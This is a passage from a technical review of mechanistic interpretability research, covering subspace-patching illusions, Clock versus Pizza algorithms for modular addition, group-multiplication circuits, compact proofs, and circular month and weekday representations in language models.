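Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small on the Mary and John task. Each of the model's MLP layers has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of neuron activity are disconnected. They trained one DAS direction on the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another on the residual stream after that layer. The table shows the percentage fall in the model's preference for the correct name, measured as a difference between output scores. A fall of 100% removes the preference, and a larger fall reverses it.

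| Patch | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| DAS direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| DAS direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Disconnected part alone | 0% | 13.9% |

For the residual stream, "disconnected" means outside the subspace that determines where three attention heads attend. These heads are known to copy the correct name. The MLP direction loses most of its effect when its disconnected part is removed, and patching the whole MLP slightly strengthens the correct answer. The residual stream direction keeps nearly all of its effect when its disconnected part is removed. The difference makes sense because everything earlier layers contribute at the last position passes through the residual stream, whereas information can bypass an MLP.

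### The reply

Wu and colleagues object that the test for illusions also rejects good explanations. In the copying network, Makelov and colleagues regard the direction of the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as faithful. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a patch along this vector moves the output from 1 to only 1.8, 20% of the original effect.

This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as patching along a direction normally requires, the output is again 5. But the same is true of the 45° direction, because the output weights (0, 2, 1) leave only one connected direction to patch. Without rescaling, the 45° direction keeps more of its effect (40%) than the faithful one does. So the test cannot identify the faithful direction in this network, with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues call the distinction between the two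 directions artificial in this network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps their roles. In GPT-2, by contrast, the connected part has 768 dimensions, and a rotation that swapped the roles would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from real models. They interpret the MLP direction's IIA of only 4.2% as a failed search. Makelov and colleagues answer that several components usually share a signal, so a component matters if intervening on it removes nearly half of the preference, even if this seldom changes the answer. In a second experiment, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may only fit the rule "return the source's answer" for that pair. The objection is sound for the second experiment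 but not for the first, which used new names, objects, places and sentence templates for testing.

The two groups still disagree about what such a direction is. Wu and colleagues consider it a fact about distributed representations, and possibly evidence of hidden causal structure. Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components holds two representations that cancel each other out. An effect that requires the second unit to take a value other than 0 shows that one can control the output through the subspace, but it isn't evidence about the algorithm the network runs on its own inputs, because no input gives the unit such a value.

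In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) compare the effect of patching part of an activation with the effect of patching all of it, which doesn't require deciding which directions are dormant. They prove that, as long as the output responds roughly linearly, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if patching the rest moves the output in the opposite direction. In the copying network, patching the 45° direction adds 4 to the output, patching the −45° direction subtracts 4, and patching both units in full has no effect.

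Such excesses are common because the DAS training objective usually keeps rewarding a larger effect. In six small language models judging a film review, the DAS direction in the last activation before the output moved the answer 2.0 to 4.8 times as far as replacing the entire input did. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained DAS to match the effect of the whole patch. Even Makelov and colleagues' residual stream direction overshoots, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole patch. IIA can hide an excess because it records only whether the answer changed.

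Another option is to find the subspaces without training on the effect of patching them. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides the activation into subspaces that share as little information as possible with each other, and patches them only afterwards. This should exclude illusory directions, which share a lot of information with the rest of the activation.

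### Activations the network never produces

No input to the copying network produces the patched state (3, 2, 1). Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that patches often create such states. For example, if a network represents weekdays as points on a circle of radius 1, Monday could be at (1, 0) and Thursday at (−0.90, 0.43). Copying only the second coordinate from Thursday to Monday gives (1, 0.43), which lies outside the circle. Copying both coordinates gives Thursday's point, which is on the circle. Grant and colleagues prove that patching individual coordinates is guaranteed to stay within a set of activations only if the set contains every combination of its coordinate values, as an upright rectangle does but a disc does not.

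They also used the Earth Mover's Distance, the average distance one must move the points of one set to turn it into the other, to compare normal and altered activations in language models. They tested three methods of altering activations: adding the average difference between two classes, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few learned directions), and DAS. For all three methods, the distance between altered and normal activations was larger than the distance between sets of normal activations.

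An intervention that produces activations outside the network's normal set is harmless if later layers ignore the change, but misleading if it activates a pathway that normal inputs leave inactive. In one example, a unit computes ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄) and outputs 0 for every normal activation of classes A and B. Adding the average difference between the classes to the class B activation (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The unit then outputs 0.5, which alone makes the network answer "A". The experiment gives the expected answer but shows nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

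To reduce divergence, Grant and colleagues add a penalty to DAS that pulls each patched activation towards the average of normal activations with the same variable values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a light penalty reduced the distance between patched and normal activations without lowering IIA. On an artificial task, the distance was 0.032 when they trained DAS only to produce the predicted answers, and 0.007 when they trained it only on a version of the penalty. IIA was above 99% both times. But the penalty reduces all divergence, harmless or not, and they warn that a small divergence can still activate a hidden pathway.

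In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) tested whether distance reveals such cases. They planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so switching them off showed exactly which successful patches had relied on them. On a task where the model chooses "he" or "she", two common distance measures did worse than chance at finding these patches, because the patches produced activations closer to normal ones than genuine successes did. A third measure, the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for how much activations normally vary in each direction. The software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses it to flag suspicious patches, but in these tests it ranged from much worse than chance to fairly good, depending on the model and task.

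Testing neurons further downstream worked better. Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into the range they have in normal runs with the same answer, then measured how much of the decision disappeared. This identified hidden pathways well when individual neurons went out of range, but unreliably when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

When visible pathways were present, 81 to 100% of DAS's successes on the "he" or "she" task relied on them. In GPT-2, penalizing abnormal activity in later layers cut that share from at least 98.5% to under 5%, while the success rate fell from 94–98% to 87–89%.

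In unmodified models, at most 0.8% of successes with standard patches relied on neurons outside their normal range. The exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement showed signs of a hidden pathway when Liu and Chen barred DAS from its usual direction and from the directions of greatest variance. These results don't settle how common the subspace illusion is, because Liu and Chen patched the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues also expect few illusions. Liu and Chen's check also detected at most 2.6% of the planted cases in which each neuron stayed within its normal range.

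### Controls

Patching random subspaces is a control that shows the effect of an arbitrary change. On average, a random subspace of 8 dimensions captures only 0.2% of the squared length of a change in a 4,096-dimensional activation, so a candidate subspace can easily have a larger effect. A stricter control chooses random directions with more weight on those along which activations vary a lot. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) warns that this control can stop being informative in models where a few dimensions have extreme values, because almost every random direction then points along those dimensions and a meaningful direction no longer stands out. Researchers usually respond by rescaling each dimension first.

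Running the search on an untrained network shows how much it can achieve without a learned algorithm. Geiger and colleagues ran DAS on random networks that performed at chance on the equality task. IIA stayed at chance in small networks but rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. Makelov and colleagues replaced the weights of GPT-2's MLP with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect than the one they had found with the original weights. A high IIA in a wide network is therefore weak evidence of a learned algorithm unless the researcher also reports the score for an untrained network of the same width. Nonlinear alignment maps make the search even more flexible.

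Researchers should test the subspace on prompts held out from training, because it may fit only the examples used to find it. For the month task, they should hold out some combinations of month and offset, and some wordings of the question. Geiger and colleagues computed their scores for the equality and BERT experiments on the training data, so the scores show that a matching subspace exists for those examples but not how well it generalises.

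None of these controls can distinguish two algorithms that predict the same answers. For "six months after August", the subspace would hold 14 under ordinary addition and the angle for February under rotation. Patching either value into any other month question should produce "February", so an IIA of 100% supports both algorithms equally. The researcher needs to patch the subspace into a prompt where the predictions differ, such as "3 + 5 =". The patched network should answer 14 if the subspace holds an ordinary sum, but an angle can't specify 14 because 2 has the same angle. Feucht and colleagues used patches of this kind to decide between the two algorithms in Llama-3.1-8B.

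## Do the clock and pizza networks run different algorithms?

Researchers found the same circles inside several networks that do modular addition, but proposed different algorithms to explain them. The task is to compute a + b mod n, the remainder when a + b is divided by n. On a clock face, for example, n = 12, so 10 + 3 gives 1. The network receives a and b as two tokens and gives each candidate answer c a score, called a logit.

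After training, the network's starting vectors for the numbers, called embeddings, often lie on circles. On one such circle, the number a is at

E_a = (cos wa, sin wa), with w = 2πf/n,

where the whole number f is the circle's frequency. With f = 1 the numbers follow each other round the circle in order. With f = 17 and n = 59, each number is 17/59 of a turn past the previous one. A network usually has several circles with different frequencies, each in its own plane.

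### Multiplying or adding

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied small transformers trained on this task and concluded that they turn addition into rotation. The network multiplies sines and cosines according to the identities

cos w(a+b) = cos wa · cos wb − sin wa · sin wb

sin w(a+b) = sin wa · cos wb + cos wa · sin wb,

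which give the point on the circle at the angle of a + b. The output layer then gives answer c the logit cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is correct. Adding up the logits from several frequencies separates the correct answer from near misses.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, called this algorithm the Clock and described another that doesn't multiply. They trained one-layer transformers with n = 59, and in some of them they fixed every attention weight at 1, so that attention could only add vectors. The sum of two embeddings is

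E_a + E_b = 2 cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

Its direction is half the angle of a + b, and its length depends only on a − b. If the first cosine is negative, the vector points the opposite way. On a clock face with f = 1, for example, these pairs all have the answer 4:

| a and b | Their angles | Direction of the sum | Length of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | 60°, 60° | 60° | 2 |
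| 1 and 3 | 30°, 90° | 60° | 1.73 |
| 0 and 4 | 0°, 120° | 60° | 1 |
| 6 and 10 | 180°, 300° | 240° | 1 |
| 5 and 11 | 150°, 330° | none | 0 |

The sums for each answer lie on a separate line through the centre. These lines divide the disc into slices, so Zhong and colleagues named the algorithm the Pizza.

The network still has to give both ends of a line the same answer. It can do this with absolute values, which two ReLU neurons can compute, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The difference |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every t. With t = w(a+b)/2, this doubles the angle to w(a+b), and the logit becomes approximately

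|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos w(a + b − c).

The first factor is the Pizza's weakness. On the clock face, the vectors for 5 and 11 add up to zero, and so do the vectors for 0 and 6, so the sum can't distinguish the first pair's answer, 4, from the second pair's, 6. When n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so, and their sums lie close together near the centre of the disc. With n = 59, neighbouring sums are 0.21 apart on the rim but only 0.0057 apart on the innermost ring.

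When Zhong and colleagues reduced the embeddings of a network with constant attention to one circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed completely for certain values of a − b. Its accuracy was 91.4% with three circles, because each frequency brings different pairs close to the centre. Each of the three circles also had a partner with twice the frequency, where numbers nearly opposite each other on the first circle almost coincide. The network made no mistakes with all six circles. A network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to answer everything correctly.

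### Two metrics

Zhong and colleagues proposed two metrics to tell the algorithms apart. The first, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in E_a and in E_b. It is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over many combinations of a, b and c. A network that uses only the sum E_a + E_b must respond identically to both, so it scores 1. For the Clock formula with one frequency, the cosine is cos w(a−b), which averages 0 over all pairs. Their example network with constant attention scored 0.99. Their example with ordinary attention, the standard example of a Clock, scored 0.33 rather than 0, so it was not a pure Clock.

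The second metric, distance irrelevance, uses only the logit of the correct answer. It takes the standard deviation of this logit among pairs with the same a − b, averages it over all differences, and divides by the standard deviation over all pairs. A pure Pizza with one frequency scores 0 because the logit depends only on a − b. The two examples scored 0.17 and 0.85. A perfect Clock would give every correct answer the same logit, so its score would be 0/0. A high value therefore shows only that the remaining variation in the logit has little to do with a − b.

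The Clock and Pizza formulas differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, so the Clock formula explains 8/π², or about 81%, of the variance in the logits even in a perfect Pizza. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (Sager, Aceituno and colleagues, 2026) found the same 81% on artificial logits, both when fitting the Clock formula to Pizza logits and when fitting the Pizza formula to Clock logits. For each circle in the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance and the Clock formula about 75%, which therefore does not mean the network was partly a Clock.

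Zhong and colleagues then varied the mix of constant and learned attention, and the networks switched from Pizza to Clock as the share of learned attention grew. But one wide transformer with fully learned attention scored as a Pizza on both metrics, so the architecture alone doesn't determine the result. Neither algorithm describes most of their networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers had circular embeddings, and the others arranged the numbers on lines or more complicated curves.

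### A common template

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Clock and Pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, 14 is the only whole number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

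A prime such as 59 has no smaller factors to use in this way, but a network can group numbers by their positions on circles instead. A neuron with frequency f responds to numbers that are close together on the circle for f, a group that McCracken and colleagues call an approximate coset. Each frequency groups the numbers differently, and the correct answer is the number that the groups have in common.

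They also prove that a network needs few frequencies. Suppose the logits are sums of cosines with m randomly chosen frequencies, and the correct answer has to beat every other by more than δm with probability at least ρ. It is enough that

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1).

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, five frequencies are enough for n = 59 and seven for n = 590. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of n in trained networks, whether they had constant attention, learned attention or no attention.

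McCracken and colleagues compare the template to breadth-first search, a standard way of exploring a network of connections, which is the same algorithm whether a programmer stores the data in a linked list or a queue. They accept that Clock and Pizza circuits may be very different implementations.

### Equal phases give a disc, independent phases a torus

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further and argue that the networks called Clocks and Pizzas also have the same geometry. They begin with preactivations, the values that enter MLP neurons before the ReLU, and model each neuron in the first layer as

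N(a, b) = cos(wa + φᴸ) + cos(wb + φᴿ).

They call this a simple neuron. The phases φᴸ and φᴿ determine which values of a and b activate it most. McCracken and colleagues found that the formula fit the first layer well in every architecture they tested. In later layers of transformers, fitting many neurons also required terms in a + b.

Their theorem concerns all the neurons with one frequency. If each neuron's two phases are equal, the preactivations form a disc in two dimensions. If the phases are independent, they form a torus in four. The proof starts by expanding each cosine:

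cos(wa + φ) = cos wa · cos φ − sin wa · sin φ.

When φᴸ = φᴿ = φ, the neuron becomes

N = (cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ.

The bracketed terms are the two coordinates of E_a + E_b. They are the same for every neuron, and only the weights cos φ and −sin φ vary. The table of all preactivations, with a row for each pair and a column for each neuron, is therefore the product of a matrix with two columns and a matrix with two rows, so its rank is at most 2. When a neuron's phases for a and b differ, the terms in a and b no longer combine. The four coordinates cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb remain, and they describe two separate circles, which together form a torus. With enough neurons of varied phases, the rank is exactly 2 when the phases for a and b match and exactly 4 when they differ.

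Real phases can fall between the two cases. Suppose the values of φᴸ are spread evenly, and let r be the length of the average of unit vectors at the angles φᴿ − φᴸ. Two principal components then explain (1 + r)/4 of the variance each, and two explain (1 − r)/4 each. Equal phases have r = 1 and independent phases r = 0. (A constant difference between the phases also has r = 1, and gives a disc in which one of the circles is turned.)

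Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues compared the clock and pizza transformers that Zhong and colleagues had published with MLP-Add, which adds the embeddings, and MLP-Concat, which places them side by side. Both transformers had the same flat disc as MLP-Add, with more than 99% of the variance in two components, whereas MLP-Concat had four equal components. If the simple-neuron formula holds, a share of 99% means that r is at least 0.98 and that a neuron's two phases typically differ by no more than about 12°, or two of the 59 steps round the circle.

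For a larger sample, they recorded the pair (a, b) that excites each neuron most. If a neuron's two phases are equal, this pair lies on the diagonal a = b once the numbers are in their order round the circle. The pairs lay on the diagonal for nearly all neurons in MLP-Add, stayed close to it in both transformers, and were spread widely in MLP-Concat. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two transformers' distributions was 0.0237 (identical distributions would give 0), although an appendix gives 0.0338. The paper is also inconsistent about the sample size. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but two appendices describe 703 of each, or 2,812 in total.

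They also computed Betti numbers for networks with one, two and three layers, training 100 of each kind. Both transformers and MLP-Add mostly had a disc in the first layer, and either a disc or a circle from the second layer on. MLP-Concat had a torus in the first layer and a circle from the second layer on. The logits of the transformers and MLP-Add formed a ring of uneven width because their size still depended on a − b. Persistent homology sometimes classified this ring as a disc, and in every case the researchers checked by hand, it had missed a small hole.

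### What the disc excludes

The MLP in these networks must receive something besides the angle of a + b. If attention had already done all of the Clock's computation, the MLP would receive only cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b), and each preactivation would be a weighted sum of these two numbers plus a constant. Pairs with the same answer would then have the same preactivations, so all 3,481 pairs would fall on 59 points of an ellipse. In the disc, however, pairs with the same answer lie at different distances from the centre, as 2 + 2, 1 + 3 and 0 + 4 do on the clock face.

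The residual connection could supply it. The MLP reads the residual stream, which still contains E_b, the embedding at the last position. If attention adds the Clock's result in the same plane, the MLP receives

(cos w(a+b) + cos wb, sin w(a+b) + sin wb).

This is again a sum of two points on a circle, and over all pairs it covers exactly the same disc. The shape alone therefore cannot rule out a Clock, but the position of each pair can. The sum's direction is now half the angle of a + 2b and its length depends on a, so pairs with the same answer no longer lie on the same line through the centre. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues coloured each point by a + b, and the plots for the two transformers and MLP-Add were nearly identical, which counts against this kind of Clock.

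A Clock signal could also bypass the MLP and reach the output layer through the residual stream. Preactivations can't show this, so ruling it out requires intervening on the attention output. Some first-layer neurons in the transformer with learned attention do contain a term in a + b, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues attribute to attention acting as a weak nonlinearity.

The disc also limits what else a network could compute. Since E_a + E_b equals E_b + E_a, the pairs (3, 1) and (1, 3) are the same point. With n = 59, subtraction must give 2 for the first pair and 57 for the second, so a network can't subtract using the disc alone. For the same reason, it can't recover a or tell whether the first number is larger. Multiplication remains possible in principle because, when n is odd, the sum of two points on the circle determines the two numbers, though not their order. MLP-Concat's torus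 distinguishes all ordered pairs, so it could be used for any of these tasks. A network that adds embeddings could learn subtraction if it had a separate set of embeddings for the second number, with b placed at the angle of −b.

### How far "the same algorithm" goes

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that both kinds of transformer implement the same algorithm. The theorem does not establish this by itself, because it assumes simple neurons, which have no term in a + b, and this excludes the Clock from the start. The evidence against a Clock in the first layer comes from the fits and from PCA, which describe what enters the neurons but not how the neurons turn a disc into a circle.

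*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) describes Nanda and colleagues' algorithm as using the attention and MLP layers together to compute cos w(a+b) and sin w(a+b). If so, a disc before the ReLU may just be an intermediate stage. The disc conflicts more directly with Zhong and colleagues' version, in which attention does the multiplication. An earlier abstract by the same group, *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, reports that both transformers have "Pizza" neurons in the first layer and "Clock" interactions in later layers and the logits.

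Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed the original metrics in an appendix, and the results also complicate the conclusion. The table gives the distance between the distributions for each pair of architectures. These distances can be compared only within a column, because each column is for a different quantity.

| Architectures compared | Phases | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
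|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.034 | 0.775 | 0.208 |
| Constant attention and MLP-Add | 0.097 | 1.273 | 0.753 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Add | 0.124 | 0.969 | 0.708 |
| Learned attention and MLP-Concat | 0.172 | 1.236 | 1.099 |

On phases and distance irrelevance, the gap between the two transformers is less than a third of the gap between the learned-attention transformer and MLP-Add. On gradient symmetricity it is 80% as large, which is hard to call close. The appendix presents the transformers' large distances from MLP-Add as evidence that they do not perform vector addition, although their first layers contain the vector-addition disc. Neither gradient symmetricity nor distance irrelevance separates every network with learned attention from every network with constant attention.

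Two networks can have the same disc but different gradients. A gradient measures the response to a small change in an embedding, and most such changes produce vectors that represent no number. Learned attention weights can shift in response to these changes, unlike constant ones. The two transformers may therefore process all 3,481 real inputs in the same way and still respond differently to altered embeddings, which matters to anyone who plans to intervene on the embeddings.

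Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a broader claim about all four architectures. They regard the disc and the torus as stages of one map from a torus to a circle, since the disc is a linear projection of the torus. But two circular embeddings always form a torus, and the correct answers can always be placed on a circle. At this level of description, the claim that the algorithms are the same could hardly be false, because the description fits any network that has circular embeddings and adds correctly, including one that runs the Clock exactly as Zhong and colleagues described it.

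A claim that names the variables in the first layer is more specific. In MLP-Concat, a researcher could replace the circle for a with the circle from another input and leave b unchanged. In MLP-Add, no part of the disc holds a separately, so a causal model with a variable for a at that point fits MLP-Concat but not MLP-Add. But a claim can be too specific. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that the components a network uses for such tasks vary with the random seed. If every choice of frequencies counted as a different algorithm, two training runs of the same network would often produce different algorithms.

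The evidence indicates that in most of these networks, constant and learned attention give the first MLP layer nearly the same disc. It doesn't show that MLP-Add and MLP-Concat use the same intermediate variables, and PCA suggests they don't.

Later work has not settled on one description. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) still presents Clock and Pizza as two algorithms, while crediting McCracken and colleagues with a unifying framework. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) describes a majority vote among Fourier features in two-layer networks. *Attacking the Representation Manifold* treats the map from torus to circle as established and correctly predicts that successful attacks on a network concentrate on the frequencies that network uses. The same prediction would also follow from either the Clock or the Pizza algorithm, since both use the same frequencies.

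Sager and colleagues tested for the Pizza in networks trained with n = 31 under many learning rules. Distance irrelevance was above 0.97 throughout. Adding the Pizza formula to the Clock formula raised the explained variance by at most 0.0012, compared with 0.19 for artificial Pizza logits. They concluded that none of the networks was a Pizza. However, their networks received the two numbers side by side, as MLP-Concat does. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also expect little dependence on a − b in that case, so the result is compatible with both accounts.

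### The same dispute over permutations

A similar disagreement arose over networks that combine permutations. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects, and doing one rearrangement after another is always equivalent to a single rearrangement. The network receives two permutations and has to output the result of combining them. Permutations form a group, as numbers under modular addition do. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two elements into an element of the set and can always be undone.

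Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, generalised the Clock to groups. A rotation by the angle wa can be written as a matrix, and multiplying the matrices for a and b gives the matrix for a + b. Every finite group has families of matrices like this, and those that do not split into smaller ones are its irreducible representations. Chughtai and colleagues found that each neuron's weights were a combination of the matrix entries from one irreducible representation, and concluded that the network multiplies the matrices.

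Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) interpreted the same kind of network differently in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*. The network's neurons gave nearly the same value to every permutation in a coset, such as the 24 that move the first object to third place. On their account, a neuron's two inputs cancel when the answer belongs to a particular coset. When they don't cancel, the neuron raises the scores of the permutations outside that coset.

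Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found both patterns in every network they examined. A neuron that has both must project onto one direction a finite set of vectors that the matrices only permute among themselves. For one four-dimensional family of matrices, the set consists of five evenly spaced vectors. The circuit has a neuron for each ordered pair of vectors b and b′, and together they give answer z the score

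−Σ bᵀ ρ(x⁻¹zy⁻¹) b′ · ReLU(aᵀ(b − b′)).

Here x and y are the input permutations, ρ gives the matrix for a permutation, a is a fixed vector, and the sum runs over all pairs. If z is correct, x⁻¹zy⁻¹ is the identity permutation, so its matrix leaves every vector in place. Pairs with b = b′ drop out because their ReLU is zero. For vectors of length 1, every other pair has a dot product of −¼, and the minus sign makes its contribution positive. A wrong z moves some b′ onto a different b, where the dot product is 1, and this can only lower the score.

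The circuit also explains why Chughtai and colleagues' networks learn one family of matrices much more often than another, even though both are four-dimensional. The smallest set of vectors has five members for the common family and ten for the rare one, so a complete circuit needs 25 neurons for the first and 100 for the second.

### Compact proofs as a test

Interventions had not shown which of the two earlier accounts was correct. Stander and colleagues' experiments were consistent with the coset account, but Wu, Jaburi and colleagues got results in the same direction from a network for which that account could not be true, so they used compact proofs instead. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method, which is based on the idea that someone who understands a network should be able to guarantee its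 accuracy without trying every input.

A program receives the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a percentage of inputs that the network is certain to answer correctly. It works in four steps:

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Calculate by how much the correct answer beats the best wrong answer in the idealised network.
3. Calculate an upper limit on how much the real network's scores can differ from these in favour of a wrong answer.
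4. Count the inputs for which the lead in step 2 is larger than the limit in step 3.

The guarantee has to hold even if the explanation is false, so a poor explanation lowers the guaranteed percentage but doesn't make it false. The program also has to be faster than running the network on all 14,400 pairs of permutations, which gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding. The circuit of permuted vectors makes this speedup possible because its scores depend only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The correct answer therefore leads by the same margin for every input, and step 2 needs only one run of the idealised network.

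Wu, Jaburi and colleagues trained 100 networks and found by exhaustive testing that their mean accuracy was 100%. Using the coset account, they could guarantee only 0% accuracy for every network. Using their own account, they could guarantee 50.4% on average and at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time exhaustive testing took. Most of these guarantees were close to 100% or 0%. Many of the low ones could be traced to the vector a varying between neurons or to pairs of vectors that had no neuron. For the 55 networks without these deviations, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

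A high guarantee is strong evidence that an explanation is nearly complete, but a guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against an explanation. The researcher has to turn an informal account into a program and may assume the worst about details the account leaves open. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues acknowledge this for the coset account. Gross and colleagues found that small, unstructured errors also add up and weaken the guarantee.

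All 100 networks had both patterns that the earlier researchers had observed, so those patterns are not enough to establish the complete circuit. This also weakens McCracken and colleagues' conjecture that approximate cosets will unify group multiplication in general, which they support by citing the coset results. Although the networks contain cosets, the cosets alone leave too much of the computation unexplained to guarantee any accuracy.

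Wu, Jaburi and colleagues cite 2024 work on modular addition by Yip and colleagues, who treat the ReLU neurons as carrying out numerical integration and use this to bound the network's error. Their work addresses how the neurons get from the two inputs' circles to the angle of their sum, a step that the geometry of preactivations leaves open.

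## Does a circle of weekdays mean the model does arithmetic on a circle?

The networks in the previous section learned only modular addition, and many of them did it by placing numbers on circles. Newer small networks fit the same pattern. In *Assign and Add* (2026), for instance, the values entering one MLP neuron closely matched the wave that a theoretical construction for modular addition predicts. Language models learn from ordinary text, but they also place weekdays and months on circles, and "What month is six months after August?" is an addition problem modulo 12. These results suggested that a language model might find February by starting at August and moving halfway round its circle of months.

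### What the circles carry

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) used sparse autoencoders to search GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for features that need more than one dimension. They grouped the autoencoders' learned directions by the angles between them and plotted what each group contributes to the activations. In both models, the weekdays lay in order around a circle in one group's plot, and the months did the same in another's.

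They then gave language models 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B completed 31 and 125 of these correctly, and Llama 3 8B completed 29 and 143. GPT-2 completed 8 and 10, about what guessing would give. GPT-2 has both circles but no working method for these questions, so a circle alone doesn't show that a model answers by rotating around it. The statistics of ordinary text are enough to produce such circles.

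Engels and colleagues tested whether the two larger models use their circles by altering the models' activations. At the position of the word "Monday", they fitted a plane in which the seven days lie on a circle. They moved the activation to another day's point in that plane and set everything outside the plane to its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation did. They also moved Mistral's activation to points in the plane where no weekday lies, and the results indicated that the angle encodes the day.

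This is good evidence that later layers get the question's starting day from the circle. It doesn't show how those layers use that day to compute the answer. If the point for Monday is replaced with the point for Thursday, the model should answer "two days from Monday" with "Saturday" whether it rotates the point, looks up a stored answer or adds 2 to Thursday's number, 4. The result for points between the days also fits all three methods, because a model that uses a table or addition could first pick the nearest weekday.

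At the last position in Mistral, the main principal components showed no obvious circle of answers. When Engels and colleagues used regression to subtract everything that depends on the starting day alone or on the offset alone, a clear circle of answers remained at layer 25. They suggested that late MLP layers might produce it with a Clock or Pizza algorithm. But the circle shows only the format of the result, since a model that adds ordinary numbers could convert the sum to that format afterwards.

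### Where the month and the offset meet

Feucht and colleagues tested Llama-3.1-8B on months, weekdays and 24-hour times, with offsets of up to two full cycles, and on 10,000 ordinary additions. For offsets within one cycle, the model answered 82% of the month questions, 92% of the weekday questions and 97% of the hour questions correctly. Across all offsets, accuracy fell to 65%, 71% and 71%. The model also did poorly on explicit questions about remainders, such as (6 + 8) mod 12.

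The month errors hint at ordinary addition. The model correctly answered all 66 questions that stay within the calendar year, such as three months after June. The totals imply that it correctly answered only about two thirds of the 78 questions that pass December with an offset of at most twelve. Rotation would treat December like any other month, so it doesn't explain this gap. For weekdays, the model got 95% right within the week and 89% right past the end of it, but that difference is too small to mean much with 49 questions.

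Feucht and colleagues used distributed alignment search (DAS) to find where the model combines its two inputs, the start and the offset. They searched for subspaces that hold each input and the answer at the last token position, separately for each task and layer. The offset reaches that position at layer 15, and the starting month, day or hour reaches it by layer 18. Just before the layer 18 MLP, swapping either input's subspace gave the predicted answer in 93 to 99% of test cases on the three cyclic tasks. Just after that MLP, the score for the starting month was about 80 percentage points lower, and the answer's subspace scored 85% for months, 94% for hours and 98% for weekdays.

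The MLP in layer 18 therefore seems to take in the start and the offset and output their combination. Ordinary addition showed the same change at the same layer, although its two inputs were harder to separate beforehand (62% and 64%). These scores are weak evidence about new questions, because the model answered only about 190 of the month questions correctly, so the same questions must recur across the 4,096 pairs used for training and testing.

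Feucht and colleagues also looked for the concepts' own circles. They could fit one at the input word throughout the layers, but at the last position they found no reliable circle of answers until layers 22 to 25. This is weak evidence against rotation at layer 18, because they searched only the five largest principal components, and the Mistral result shows that other variation can hide a circle of answers.

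### Why 14 matters

Suppose a model is asked which month comes six months after August, which is month 8. If it adds, it gets 14. If it rotates by 30° per month, it gets 420°, which is the same angle as 60°, the angle for month 2. Both lead to the answer "February", so we can't tell from the answer which one the model computed.

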